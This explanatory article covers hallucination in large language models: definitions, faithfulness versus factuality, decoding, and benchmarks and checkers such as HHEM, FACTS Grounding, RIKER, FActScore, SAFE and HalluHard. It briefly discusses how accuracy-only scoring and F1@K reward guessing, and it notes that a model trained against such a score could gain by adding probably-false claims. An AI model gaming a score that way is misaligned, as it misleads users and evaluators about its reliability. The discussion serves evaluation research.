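# Hallucination in large language models: measuring grounding, and the effects of temperature and optimisation pressure

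## What hallucination and grounding mean

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting what comes next, based on patterns in a very large body of earlier writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek run on such models. Most of what they write is fluent, but some of it states as fact something that no document or other evidence supports. Researchers call this a hallucination. The word came from computer vision. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) note in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* that it once had a favourable sense there and meant filling in plausible detail missing from an image. Researchers in machine translation then used it for output unrelated to the sentence being translated, and the unfavourable sense remained.

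In a small test on 11 November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, 2026). ChatGPT, running GPT-5, replied that the letters can mean different things and that a common meaning is "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", whose initials don't match. DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". PGGB is the name of a real program, the PanGenome Graph Builder, which maps the genetic variation among many genomes (Garrison, Guarracino and colleagues, *Building pangenome graphs*, 2024). None of the chatbots gave that answer, and none said "I don't know", a response called abstention.

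For most uses, a hallucination can be defined as a plausible statement by a model that its source, or the available evidence, does not support. Whether the source supports a statement and whether the evidence supports it are different questions, and much of the confusion in the field comes from merging them.

### Faithfulness and factuality

Faithfulness is agreement with the document or prompt, and factuality is agreement with the world, as checked against outside evidence. A summary of a news article can have either one without the other. The PGGB question came with no document, so its answer could be judged only on factuality.

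Faithfulness to a source and factual accuracy can easily conflict. In *A Glitch in the Matrix?*, Monea, Peyrard and colleagues (2023) built a collection of paragraphs that contradict well-known facts, one of which places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. A model that reads this paragraph and answers "Rome" is faithful to the text but factually wrong, while "Paris" would be correct but unfaithful. They offered several models a choice between the paragraph's answer and the true one. GPT-4 Turbo picked the paragraph's answer 1% of the time, and 28% of the time when the prompt told it to rely on the text alone. The much smaller Mistral 7B picked it 90% of the time without that instruction and 92% with it. These figures are for 2023 models and are now out of date, but they show why a single ranking for "hallucination" is hard to defend, since Mistral was better at following the document and GPT-4 Turbo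 was better at resisting false information in it.

True additions to a source are harder to classify. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, discuss a BBC article on Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London. The article never gives the year of the election. One model's summary put it in 2016, which was correct, and so did the BBC journalist's own one-sentence summary. (The model also called the candidate "Zac Goldwin", which was not correct.)

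Researchers also distinguish intrinsic from extrinsic hallucinations, according to how a statement departs from its source. As Ji and colleagues define them, an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, while an extrinsic hallucination is neither supported nor contradicted by it. Their example is an article reporting that the US regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary that gives the year as 2021 contains an intrinsic hallucination. A summary that adds that China has started trials of a COVID-19 vaccine contains an extrinsic one, because the article does not mention those trials.

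An extrinsic hallucination can therefore be true, like the year 2016. Maynez and colleagues had three annotators judge each of 2,500 summaries, written by four models and by journalists for the same 500 articles, and found hallucinations in more than 70% of them. Most of the hallucinations were extrinsic, and over 90% of the extrinsic ones were false. Current models are far stronger, so these percentages should not be applied to them. Researchers still disagree about whether true additions are acceptable. Maynez and colleagues accept them when they improve the summary, but Ji and colleagues report that most of the literature treats them with caution because a reader cannot check them against the source.

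### The HalluLens taxonomy

Most questions to a chatbot come without a source text, which makes it unclear what "extrinsic" should mean. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) addressed this by dividing hallucinations into two types, factuality and faithfulness. In *HalluLens*, a benchmark from Meta and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) object that this turns every factual error into a hallucination. They keep the older terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" but change what the output is compared with, and they treat factuality separately. In their definitions, an intrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the input, while an extrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the model's training data and the input neither supports nor refutes it.

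They separate hallucination from factuality for two reasons. First, judging factuality requires an authority outside the model, and people can dispute which one to use, whereas hallucination in their sense concerns only material the model had access to. Second, the remedies differ, because abstention prevents hallucinations without adding knowledge, while supplying fresh documents adds it.

Bang and colleagues give the example of a model whose training data end in September 2023. Asked in December 2024 when the latest Summer Olympics took place, the model answers Tokyo, 2021. This is false, since Paris held the Games in 2024, but it matches the training data, so they count it as a factual error, not a hallucination. They also ask about Storyhouse, a nonexistent bookstore in Hong Kong. A model that describes the store's unique collection of novels has produced an extrinsic hallucination, and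 more narrowly a fabrication, which is a specific answer about something that does not exist or is absent from the source.

This scheme is hard to apply because outsiders can rarely search a company's training data. Bang and colleagues instead test models with questions drawn from Wikipedia, on the assumption that nearly all advanced models trained on it, and with invented names that no training text could cover. They also exempt any statement that some part of the data supports, so a popular myth repeated from the web would not count as a hallucination. The taxonomy is useful for finding causes, but it changes little for somebody who books a trip based on a wrong answer. The broader definition given earlier does count the Tokyo answer as a hallucination, because evidence available in December 2024 contradicted it.

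### What counts as support

A statement is grounded when identifiable evidence supports its meaning, whatever words it uses. Some writers call this "semantic grounding". In *Grounding and Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2024), the evidence is a knowledge base that the user chooses, such as the articles a healthcare company considers authoritative. Every claim in a response must trace back to a document in that knowledge base.

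*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) turns this into a test that a person can apply. A statement *s* passes against a passage *P* if a typical reader would affirm the sentence "According to *P*, *s*". In one example, the passage gives George Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the release of his first solo album, *Wonderwall Music*, as November 1968. The statement that Harrison was 25 when the album came out passes because a reader can easily work out his age from the dates. A check that only matched words would miss this, since the passage never states his age. If the chatbot's sentence was "he was 25 years old", the annotator first has to work out from the conversation who "he" is and which moment is meant.

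Rashkin and colleagues deliberately do not assess whether the passage itself is true, so a grounded statement can be false. For example, "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" is grounded in a paragraph that places the tower there.

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) argues that anyone who reports a hallucination has made three choices, usually without stating them: what counts as the truth, how much of it the model had access to, and which source takes precedence when sources conflict. Suppose a model is given a document that says "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and is asked where Holmes lives. It replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. This reply is a hallucination if the document is the authority, but correct if the real world is.

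Under Liu and colleagues' own definition, each claim is true, false or unknown, and only a false claim makes the answer a hallucination. The sentence about Chinese vaccine trials would be unknown if checked against the Ebola article alone, so they would not count it as a hallucination, although it is Ji and colleagues' standard example of the extrinsic type.

### How a model writes, and what shapes it

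A model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. A decoding rule then picks one token, the program adds it to the text, and the process repeats.

Kalai and colleagues use the unfinished sentence "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on…". Suppose the model is choosing among only three months, with made-up scores of 2 for March, 1 for June and 0 for October. Dividing the exponential of each score (7.39, 2.72 and 1) by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here March. Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so it would write June about one time in four. Temperature is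 a setting that rescales the scores before they are converted into probabilities, which widens or narrows the gaps between the probabilities.

If the birthday never occurred in the training text, the model still computes scores and converts them into probabilities that add up to 100%, and the rule for picking tokens still returns a month and then a day. The model has no separate mechanism for abstaining. It outputs "I don't know", like any other sequence of tokens, only if training has made that sequence probable enough.

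Training sets the scores, often in three stages. In pretraining, the developer adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it gives high probability to the token that came next in an enormous quantity of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that this stage can produce false statements even when the text contains no errors. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example prompts paired with good answers, which makes it respond like an assistant instead of continuing a document. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, a grader gives each one a numerical reward, and training makes high-reward answers more probable. The grader may be a person, another model, or a program that compares the answer with a key.

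Bang and colleagues list all of these stages and the decoding rule as possible sources of hallucination. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, group the causes by data, training and inference (running the finished model) and add that they compound; for example, a gap in the data may combine with an unstable decoding rule. It is therefore risky to blame any single stage when the only evidence comes from a finished chatbot.

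### Optimisation pressure

Optimisation pressure is how strongly training or selection pushes a model's outputs towards a high score on some objective. It has no standard unit, so studies use proxy measures.

The simplest measure of optimisation pressure is the number of training steps, or updates to the model, though updates may be much larger in one experiment than in another. Other studies measure how far the trained model has moved from the starting model, usually by comparing the probabilities the two give to the same text. A program can also apply pressure without training by generating *n* answers to one prompt and keeping the one that scores best, with a larger *n* meaning more pressure. These measures can't be converted into one another, so a result obtained by picking the best of 64 answers does not show how many training steps would have the same effect.

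Developers also apply optimisation pressure when they choose between models by benchmark score. Kalai and colleagues argue that such scores influence the choice of data, architectures and algorithms throughout development. They ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and almost never declined to answer. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and gave no answer to the remaining 63.2%. A developer who ranks models by accuracy would choose o4-mini, even though it gave more than three times as many wrong answers.

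### Why a hallucination rate needs its conditions

Liu and colleagues argue that reporting that a technique "reduces hallucinations by 40%" means very little without stating the task. They point out that a model can become more faithful in its summaries and less accurate about the world, because the two tests use different standards of truth.

The denominator matters as much. In *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), which tests answers against long documents, a single ungrounded claim fails the whole response. An answer with nine supported claims and one unsupported claim has an error rate of 10% by claims and 100% by responses. For short answers, errors can be divided by all questions or only by those the model tried to answer. Bang and colleagues' results on 5,000 questions drawn from Wikipedia, all for models from 2024, show how much this choice affects the measured rate.

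| Model | Declined | Wrong, as a share of attempted answers | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Right, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.1% | 48.4% | 8.2% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o | 4.1% | 45.2% | 43.3% | 52.6% |

The column for errors as a share of all questions is calculated from the published figures. Llama attempted 16.9% of the questions and got 48.4% of those wrong, so it answered 8.2% of all questions incorrectly. Llama hallucinates slightly more than GPT-4o as a share of attempted answers, but about a fifth as often as a share of all questions. It is also far less useful, since it answers fewer than one question in ten correctly.

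Benchmarks score declined questions differently. *HalluScore* (2026) counts a cautious answer as no hallucination. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* disqualifies evasive responses, even fully grounded ones. Most of the popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed give an abstention zero, the same as a wrong answer. The wording of the prompt can change the result just as much. When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini that only correct answers would earn credit and that it should guess if unsure, its share of wrong answers on the same SimpleQA questions rose from 20.8% to 76.7%.

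## Checking an answer against a supplied document

When a model answers from a document the user has supplied, checking the answer means comparing it with the document to see whether its claims are supported. The checker does not have to establish whether those claims are true. A person can do this, but checking thousands of answers requires a program, which also makes mistakes. Any published hallucination rate therefore reflects errors by both the model and the checker.

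### Why counting shared words fails

The oldest automatic method measures how many words or runs of words two texts have in common. Researchers have long used one family of these scores, ROUGE, to grade summaries. For example, a summary might copy the source sentence "The US regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019" but change the year to 2021. The two sentences contradict each other, but nine of their ten words match, so the simplest version (ROUGE-1) gives the summary 90%. A second summary, "In 2019 American officials cleared the earliest jab against Ebola", means the same as the source but gets 40%, because only "in", "2019", "the" and "Ebola" match. Counting pairs of neighbouring words instead (ROUGE-2) widens the gap, with 89% for the false summary and 11% for the correct one.

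A claim can use the same words as its source and still mean something different. Vectara, a company that sells software for answering questions from documents, gives an example in its notes on an early version of the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), which rates support from 0 to 1. The source is "Mark Wahlberg was a fan of Manny" and the claim is "Manny was a fan of Mark Wahlberg". The pair scores 100% on ROUGE-1 but close to 0 on HHEM. Another source sentence describes a man walking into a bar and buying a drink. HHEM gives the claim "A bloke swigs alcohol at a pub" a score of 0.61, although the only word it shares with the source is "a". That score is only slightly above the pass mark of 0.5, which seems fair, since the man might have bought a soft drink.

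### Entailment checking

HHEM is trained to recognise entailment. One text entails another if a reader who accepts the first would also accept the second, which is close to the "According to *P*, *s*" test that Rashkin and colleagues wrote for human annotators. An entailment checker usually splits the answer into sentences, pairs each sentence with passages from the source, classifies it as supported, contradicted or not mentioned, and combines the results into one score. Ji and colleagues call a contradicted sentence an intrinsic hallucination and an unmentioned one an extrinsic hallucination.

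One of the judge prompts in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* has a fourth label for sentences that need no support, such as greetings and opinions. In its toy example, the source describes apples as red and bananas as yellow. "Bananas are green" is contradicted, a remark that bananas cost less than apples is unsupported, and "Enjoy your fruit!" is not counted because it needs no support.

In a longer example with made-up numbers, a clinic's web page has two passages. According to the first, the clinic opens at 8 am on weekdays and closes at noon on Saturdays. According to the second, flu vaccines are free for patients over 65 and cost everyone else £15. A chatbot answers a patient in five sentences, and the checker estimates the probability that each passage supports each sentence.

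| Sentence in the answer | Support from the hours passage | Support from the prices passage | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clinic opens at eight on weekday mornings. | 0.97 | 0.02 | Supported |
| On Saturdays it shuts at midday. | 0.96 | 0.01 | Supported |
| Over-65s pay nothing for a flu vaccine. | 0.01 | 0.98 | Supported |
| Everyone else pays £50. | 0.01 | 0.03 | Contradicted |
| You don't need an appointment. | 0.08 | 0.04 | Not mentioned |

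The checker keeps the higher of the two numbers for each sentence, since one passage is enough to support a sentence. The average of 0.97, 0.96, 0.98, 0.03 and 0.08 is 0.60, so the answer passes if the pass mark is 0.5. If the checker uses the lowest sentence score instead, the answer scores 0.03 and fails.

Padding an answer can raise its average score. Five more correct sentences about the opening hours, each scoring 0.97, would lift the average to 0.79 without correcting the price. Using the lowest sentence score avoids this but penalises long answers. If every sentence has an independent 2% chance of being unsupported, a five-sentence answer passes 90% of the time and a twenty-sentence answer only 67%. Which rule is better depends on the use. A patient who stays at home because of the £50 price gets little benefit from the correct opening hours, which is an argument for using the lowest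 score in medicine or law.

The pairing step can also fail when the evidence for a statement is spread across passages. If one passage gives George Harrison's date of birth and another gives the release date of his album, neither alone supports the statement that he was 25 when the album came out. A checker that compares the statement with one passage at a time will reject it, even though it is grounded in the two passages together.

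### Small trained checkers

Checking every sentence against every passage with a large model is also expensive, since a ten-sentence answer and a twenty-passage source require 200 comparisons. *MiniCheck* (2024) presents a much smaller checker, with 770 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), that matched GPT-4's accuracy at a four-hundredth of the cost. Its developers used GPT-4 to write training examples with realistic, hard-to-spot factual errors. The checker learned from these to test each fact in a claim separately and to combine information from several sentences, as the Harrison case requires. GPT-4 is now an old model, so matching its accuracy is less impressive than it was in 2024, but the saving still matters to anyone who wants to check every answer a chatbot gives.

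HHEM is another small checker. Vectara trained the first version on general entailment examples and then on texts that people had labelled for factual consistency. It could read only 512 tokens (a few hundred words) of source and answer combined. The company has since replaced it with versions that accept longer texts, and uses the commercial version, HHEM-2.3, to run a public leaderboard.

For the current leaderboard, Vectara gives each model more than 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens, and asks for a short summary of each that uses only what the article contains. HHEM gives each summary one score, and anything below 0.5 counts as hallucinated. Vectara excludes refusals from the hallucination rate and reports a separate "answer rate". A model that refuses to summarise 50 of 1,000 articles and hallucinates in 95 of the other 950 summaries has a hallucination rate of 10% and an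 answer rate of 95%.

When Vectara launched this version in late 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap Google model, had the lowest rate at 3.3%. The much more capable Gemini 3 Pro had 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. Rates were higher for long articles than for short ones, and for dense material such as a chip's reference manual than for a plain news story. They were also higher than on the old leaderboard, which used 1,000 easier articles, so a model's rate could rise from the old leaderboard to the new one even if the model hadn't changed.

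The reliability of these rates depends on how well HHEM agrees with people. Vectara's *Hallucination Detection* compares the commercial HHEM-2.3 with the free HHEM-2.1-Open on answers labelled by human annotators. On one set of news summaries, the commercial version detected at least 76% of the hallucinated ones at every source length, while the free version never detected more than 38%. The free version gave the typical hallucinated summary a score of at least 0.64, which is a pass.

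A harder test set, drawn from media interviews, includes subtle shifts of meaning and opinions presented as facts. For this set, Vectara reports balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bad answers caught and the share of good answers passed. Guessing would score 50%. HHEM-2.3 scored about 78% on both short and long sources, while the free version scored 72% on short sources and 63% on long ones. But on meeting transcripts both versions did better with longer sources, so length alone does not explain the errors.

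The vendor tested a product it sells and compared it only with its own free alternative. Even if the reported results are accurate, a checker that misses up to a quarter of hallucinated summaries can lower a leaderboard rate by several points, while false alarms raise it. The gap between 3.3% and 13.6% is probably real, but a one-point gap may come from the checker's errors.

### Panels of judge models

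The other common approach is to use a large general model as the judge. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Grounding* (2024) introduced the best-known benchmark of this kind. It has 1,719 examples, half of them private so that developers can't train on them. Each example contains a document, a user's request and an instruction to answer from the document alone. The documents cover medicine, law, finance, technology and retail. They average about 2,500 tokens but can be up to 32,000 tokens long (roughly 20,000 words).

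The wording of the judge's instructions made a large difference. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* reports a test of seven prompts on 402 human-labelled responses. When the prompt asked only whether the whole response was accurate, Gemini 1.5 Pro passed 95% of the ungrounded responses. When it had to label every sentence and copy out the supporting excerpt, it passed 56% of them and rejected hardly any more of the grounded responses. This is decent evidence for checking each sentence separately, although a judge that passes more than half of the ungrounded responses is still weak.

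The score combines verdicts from several judge models, because models tend to rate their own writing more highly, in this case by about 3% on average. The first version averaged the verdicts of Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each judge applies the worst-sentence rule.

That rule alone would reward saying as little as possible. Suppose a user asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, and the model replies that the company faced challenges which affected its revenue. The document supports this answer, but the user has learned nothing. The benchmark therefore disqualifies evasive responses, though its first version did so only when all three judges agreed that a response was evasive. Disqualifying these responses lowered scores by 1% to 5% and moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second. The judges agreed with people less on evasiveness than on grounding, perhaps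 because "sufficiently helpful" is a vaguer standard than "supported".

Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, kept the same questions but replaced the judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. They tested the new judges on 320 responses that people had labelled, 252 as grounded and 68 as ungrounded. The counts below are calculated from their published rates.

| Judge | Grounded responses passed (of 252) | Ungrounded responses passed (of 68) | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
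|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 210 | 35 | 75.9% | 65.3 |
| GPT-5 | 183 | 22 | 71.6% | 65.2 |
| Imaginary judge that passes everything | 252 | 68 | 78.8% | 44.1 |

The imaginary judge in the last row has the highest accuracy because most of the responses were grounded, so Cheng and colleagues chose their judges by macro-F1 instead. The F1 score for a label combines how often the judge is right when it uses that label with how many of the responses that deserve the label it finds. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for "grounded" and "ungrounded", so a judge that ignores the rarer label does badly. By this measure the new judges beat the old ones on the same responses, where GPT-4o scored 59.7 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 53.2. But Gemini 2.5 Flash still passed about half of the ungrounded responses, and GPT-5 rejected more than a quarter of the grounded ones.

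In the results from December 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest on grounding, at 74.2%. Gemini 2.5 Flash (69.9%), GPT-5 (69.6%) and Gemini 3 Pro (69.0%) came next, but their scores were too close to rank, given margins of about two points. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 62.1%, GPT-5.1 50.0%, o3 36.2% and o4-mini 29.3%. Newer models did not always do better, as GPT-5.1 scored well below GPT-5, and Gemini 3 Pro scored below Gemini 2.5 Pro.

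The ranking is more informative than the percentages, because the judges' errors distort the scores. If the two judges made errors at the rates in the table, a model whose answers were all grounded would score only about 78%, and one with no grounded answers would still score 42%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 74.2% therefore doesn't mean that a quarter of its answers contained a hallucination. The error rates can't be the same for every model, because o4-mini scored below 42%, though evasive answers may account for part of its low score.

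The ranking may slightly favour Google and OpenAI, whose models are now the two judges. If the earlier 3% bias still holds, a favourable judge would add less than two points to the two judges' average score, too little to explain the gap between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

Scores from different panels of judges shouldn't be compared either. *FACTS Grounding*, a page on the benchmark results site LLM Stats, lists 87.8% for a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, while Cheng and colleagues measured 74.2% for the model. The preview was not identical to the model they tested, but different judges are the more likely reason for most of the 14-point difference.

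Showing a judge model the hallucinations people have already found can improve its verdicts. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), from Vectara, introduces FaithJudge. Before judging a new summary of an article, the judge model is given hallucinations that human annotators marked in other models' summaries of the same article. Its verdicts then agree with people notably more often than those of earlier automatic methods. This suits a fixed benchmark, where every new model summarises the same articles. It would not help a company check answers about a newly signed contract, because nobody has labelled any summaries of it.

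### Documents written from a database

Another option is to score answers without a judge. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, used a method called RIKER, in which a program fills a database with invented people, organisations and facts. It then uses fixed templates to write documents from the database, and generates questions whose answers it can look up. Because the database contains every fact in the documents, the program can also identify what they leave out. It can score answers by rule and generate a new set of documents at any time, so a model can't have memorised them in training.

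The questions test three abilities. Some ask for a fact in a single document, and the share answered correctly is the model's grounding score. Others require combining several documents, for example to count or add things up. The rest ask about entities that appear nowhere in the documents, or about details that a given document omits, and the share of these that the model gets wrong is its fabrication rate. Any specific answer about a nonexistent entity is fabricated, so no judge has to decide whether a passage partly supports it.

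Roig tested 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download, ranging from 1 billion parameters to several hundred billion. He gave all 35 models 32,000 tokens of documents, 26 of them also 128,000, and 11 of them 200,000. With repeated runs at four temperature settings, the experiment used 172 billion tokens, nearly all of them from the same documents being processed repeatedly. This repetition reduces random error but doesn't add variety. All the documents are in English and come from templates, so they are probably tidier than a real company's files. Roig, who works at the AI company Kamiwaza, also designed the method, and nobody has yet reproduced the results with a different one.

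The main finding is that models good at finding facts are not always good at avoiding fabrication. Llama 3.1 70B, from Meta, answered 90.18% of the single-document questions correctly, and GLM 4.5 Air, from the Chinese company Zhipu, answered 91.47%. On the trick questions, Llama fabricated 49.50% of the time and GLM 3.37%. A test limited to facts present in the documents would have ranked the two models as near equals. FACTS Grounding has this limitation because every request in it can be answered from the document.

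| Model | Grounding, 32K tokens | Fabrication, 32K | Fabrication, 128K | Fabrication, 200K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 97.72% | 1.19% | 3.19% | not tested |
| GLM 4.5 Air | 91.47% | 3.37% | 12.43% | not tested |
| GLM 4.6 | 94.84% | 7.04% | 13.75% | 69.53% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 94.64% | 7.04% | 7.99% | 10.25% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 95.08% | 26.51% | 30.62% | not tested |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 96.73% | 28.08% | 38.82% | 43.29% |
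| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.18% | 49.50% | 56.67% | not tested |

These are best-case figures. Roig took each number from the temperature and hardware that gave the model its best result on that measure, so a model may not reach its grounding and fabrication scores under the same settings. Even so, only 7 of the 35 models fabricated answers less than 10% of the time at 32,000 tokens, and the typical model fabricated answers to about a quarter of the trick questions.

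Model size does not explain the differences. Among the Llama 3.1 models, the 8-billion-parameter version fabricated 40% of the time, the 70-billion version 50%, and the 405-billion version 27%. Roig concludes that resistance to fabrication comes from training and is similar within model families, with GLM models having low fabrication rates throughout. That is plausible, but the study did not examine the models' training, and GLM 4.7 fabricated 16% of the time in its best case.

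Small differences in the table mean little, because the same model's rate can vary noticeably with the setup it runs on. Qwen3 235B fabricated 21.6% of the time on one server and 24.0% on another with the same hardware. DeepSeek V3.1 had a rate of 6.4% on Nvidia chips and 14.4% on AMD chips at the same temperature. Roig suspects that different versions of the software running the model caused this gap. The test included no closed models, so its results can't be compared with those for GPT-5 or Gemini on the other benchmarks.

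Nearly every model did worse with longer documents. As length rose from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, overall accuracy fell by a median of 10.4 percentage points, and fabrication rose for most models. A few weak models fabricated less but got more of the ordinary questions wrong. At 200,000 tokens, none of the 11 remaining models kept fabrication below 10%, though those 11 did not include GLM 4.5, the best model at both shorter lengths.

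The decline was sometimes abrupt. Qwen3 Next's rate of fabricated answers to the trick questions rose from 7% to 10% over the whole range. GLM 4.6 also started at 7%, but rose to 14% at 128,000 tokens and 70% at 200,000, where its grounding score had also dropped to 58%. Someone comparing the two models only at 32,000 tokens would not have seen this difference, and most benchmark documents are far shorter than that.

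## Checking claims in long answers against outside evidence

Most questions to a chatbot come without a document, so a checker has to find evidence before it can check the answer. In a long answer, a single paragraph can contain a dozen facts, some right and some wrong, and one verdict on the whole paragraph wouldn't show which are which. Researchers therefore split the answer into atomic claims, short statements with one checkable fact each, and look up each claim separately.

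### Splitting an answer and scoring its precision

Min, Krishna and colleagues introduced this method in *FActScore* (2023). They asked models for biographies of people who have Wikipedia pages, split each biography into atomic claims and checked every claim against Wikipedia. A biography's precision is the share of its claims that Wikipedia supports. A model's score is its average precision over the biographies it writes, excluding refusals.

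A real person's career shows how the steps work. Monperrus (2026), in *MonperrusBench*, asked about thirty models for a biography of himself and marked the errors from his own knowledge. He is a software researcher who took his PhD at the University of Rennes 1 in 2008 and then held a research post at TU Darmstadt in Germany. Suppose a model writes: "Monperrus received his PhD from the University of Rennes 1 in 2007. He then worked at TU Darmstadt." (The wrong year is a real error, which Gemini 3 Pro and two other models made.)

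A language model first splits the two sentences into three claims: that Monperrus has a PhD from Rennes 1, that he received it in 2007, and that he then worked at TU Darmstadt. Because "He then worked at TU Darmstadt" is unclear on its own, the model rewrites it as "Martin Monperrus worked at TU Darmstadt after his PhD". The checker then searches for passages relevant to each claim, and a judge model decides whether they support it. An accurate CV would support the first and third claims and contradict the second, giving a precision of two out of three, or 67%.

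In 2023, human checkers found that Wikipedia supported 58% of the claims in ChatGPT's biographies and 71% of those in biographies by Perplexity, which searches the web before it answers. Human checking was slow and expensive, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version, whose average scores came within two percentage points of the human ones. Averages can be this close even if the program misclassifies many individual claims, because wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected claims cancel out.

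### Why SAFE adds recall

Precision scores favour short answers. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, wrote the shortest biography of Monperrus and made no errors. The longest, from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, was eight times as long and contained at least ten errors. We can't tell from the error counts alone how much of that difference comes from accuracy and how much from brevity.

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024) tried to correct for this in *Long-form factuality in large language models*. Their checker, SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), splits the answer into claims and rewrites them as above, then discards any irrelevant to the question. For each remaining claim, a language model writes a Google query, reads the results, writes more queries if needed, and gives a verdict. SAFE searches the web, so it isn't limited to people and things with a Wikipedia page.

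They also added recall to the score. Recall normally means the share of all the relevant facts that an answer includes, but nobody can list every fact that belongs in an open-ended answer. Wei and colleagues replaced that unknown total with a fixed number, *K*, which stands for how many supported facts a reader would want. If an answer has *S* supported claims and *N* unsupported ones, then:

- precision *P* = *S* / (*S* + *N*)
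- recall *R* = *S* / *K*, or 1 if *S* is larger than *K*
- F1@K = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), or 0 if nothing is supported

The table applies this to two answers to the same question, one with 8 of its 10 claims supported and the other with 3 of 3.

| Answer | Precision | Recall at K=10 | F1@10 | F1@3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 claims supported | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 3 of 3 claims supported | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 1.00 |

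The short answer has higher precision, but the long one has a higher F1@10. If the reader needs only three facts, the short answer scores higher on F1@3 too. The choice of *K* is therefore a judgement about how many facts readers want, and it can reverse a ranking. Wei and colleagues reported results for *K*=64 and *K*=178, the median and maximum number of relevant facts in the answers they collected. At *K*=64, both answers here would score badly, with 0.22 for the long one and 0.09 for the short one.

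F1@K also rewards some guessing. Adding a fourth claim to the short answer raises its F1@10 from 0.46 to 0.57 if the claim is supported and lowers it to 0.43 if it isn't. Adding the claim therefore raises the expected score if it has more than about a 23% chance of being right, so a model trained against this score could gain by adding claims that are probably false. Kalai and colleagues criticise a stronger version of this incentive in benchmarks that score both wrong answers and abstentions as zero.

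### The HalluHard benchmark

By 2025 the strongest models made few errors on these tests. OpenAI tested five of its models with web browsing on FActScore and on two sets of questions from LongFact, the collection Wei and colleagues wrote for SAFE. The average hallucination rates ranged from 0.6% to 5.7%.

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, February 2026) is a much harder test. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, medical guidelines and research, and 200 on programming. A second language model plays the user and writes two follow-up questions, each based on the conversation so far, so every conversation has three answers. The model being tested is prompted to cite a source in the text for its factual claims.

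In the three subjects other than programming, a program extracts the cited claims from each answer and picks five at random. The judge searches the web for each cited work and opens the full text where it can, including PDFs. It checks whether the work exists and matches the details in the citation (the reference test) and whether the work supports the claim (the content test). A claim that fails either test counts as a hallucination.

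One of their examples concerns SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions that Kalai and colleagues used. A model wrote that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge" and cited the paper that introduced it. The claim passes the reference test because the paper exists and the citation is correct, but it fails the content test because, according to the paper, the answers should not change over time.

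The judge reads each programming answer as a whole, because a function that looks invented may be defined elsewhere in the same code. It fails the answer if it finds a nonexistent package, a wrong installation instruction or a misused function. The programming figures are therefore shares of answers, while the others are shares of claims, and the published average mixes the two.

To limit cost, the published results use 100 opening questions from each of the first three subjects and all 200 on programming. For each model, that gives up to 1,500 claims in each of the first three subjects and 600 programming answers. Without web search, average hallucination rates ranged from 53.8% for GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched on to 85.1% for GPT-5-nano. The lowest rate overall was 30.2%, for Claude Opus 4.5 with web search.

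These rates are far higher than OpenAI's, partly because the questions are more obscure and the standard is stricter. A true claim attached to the wrong source counts as a hallucination here, so Opus 4.5's 30.2% is closer to the share of its claims that a reader could not confirm from the citations than to the share that were false.

### What web search changed

Two of the models took the test both with and without web search.

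| Subject | Opus 4.5, no search | Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.2 (reasoning), no search | GPT-5.2 (reasoning), search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
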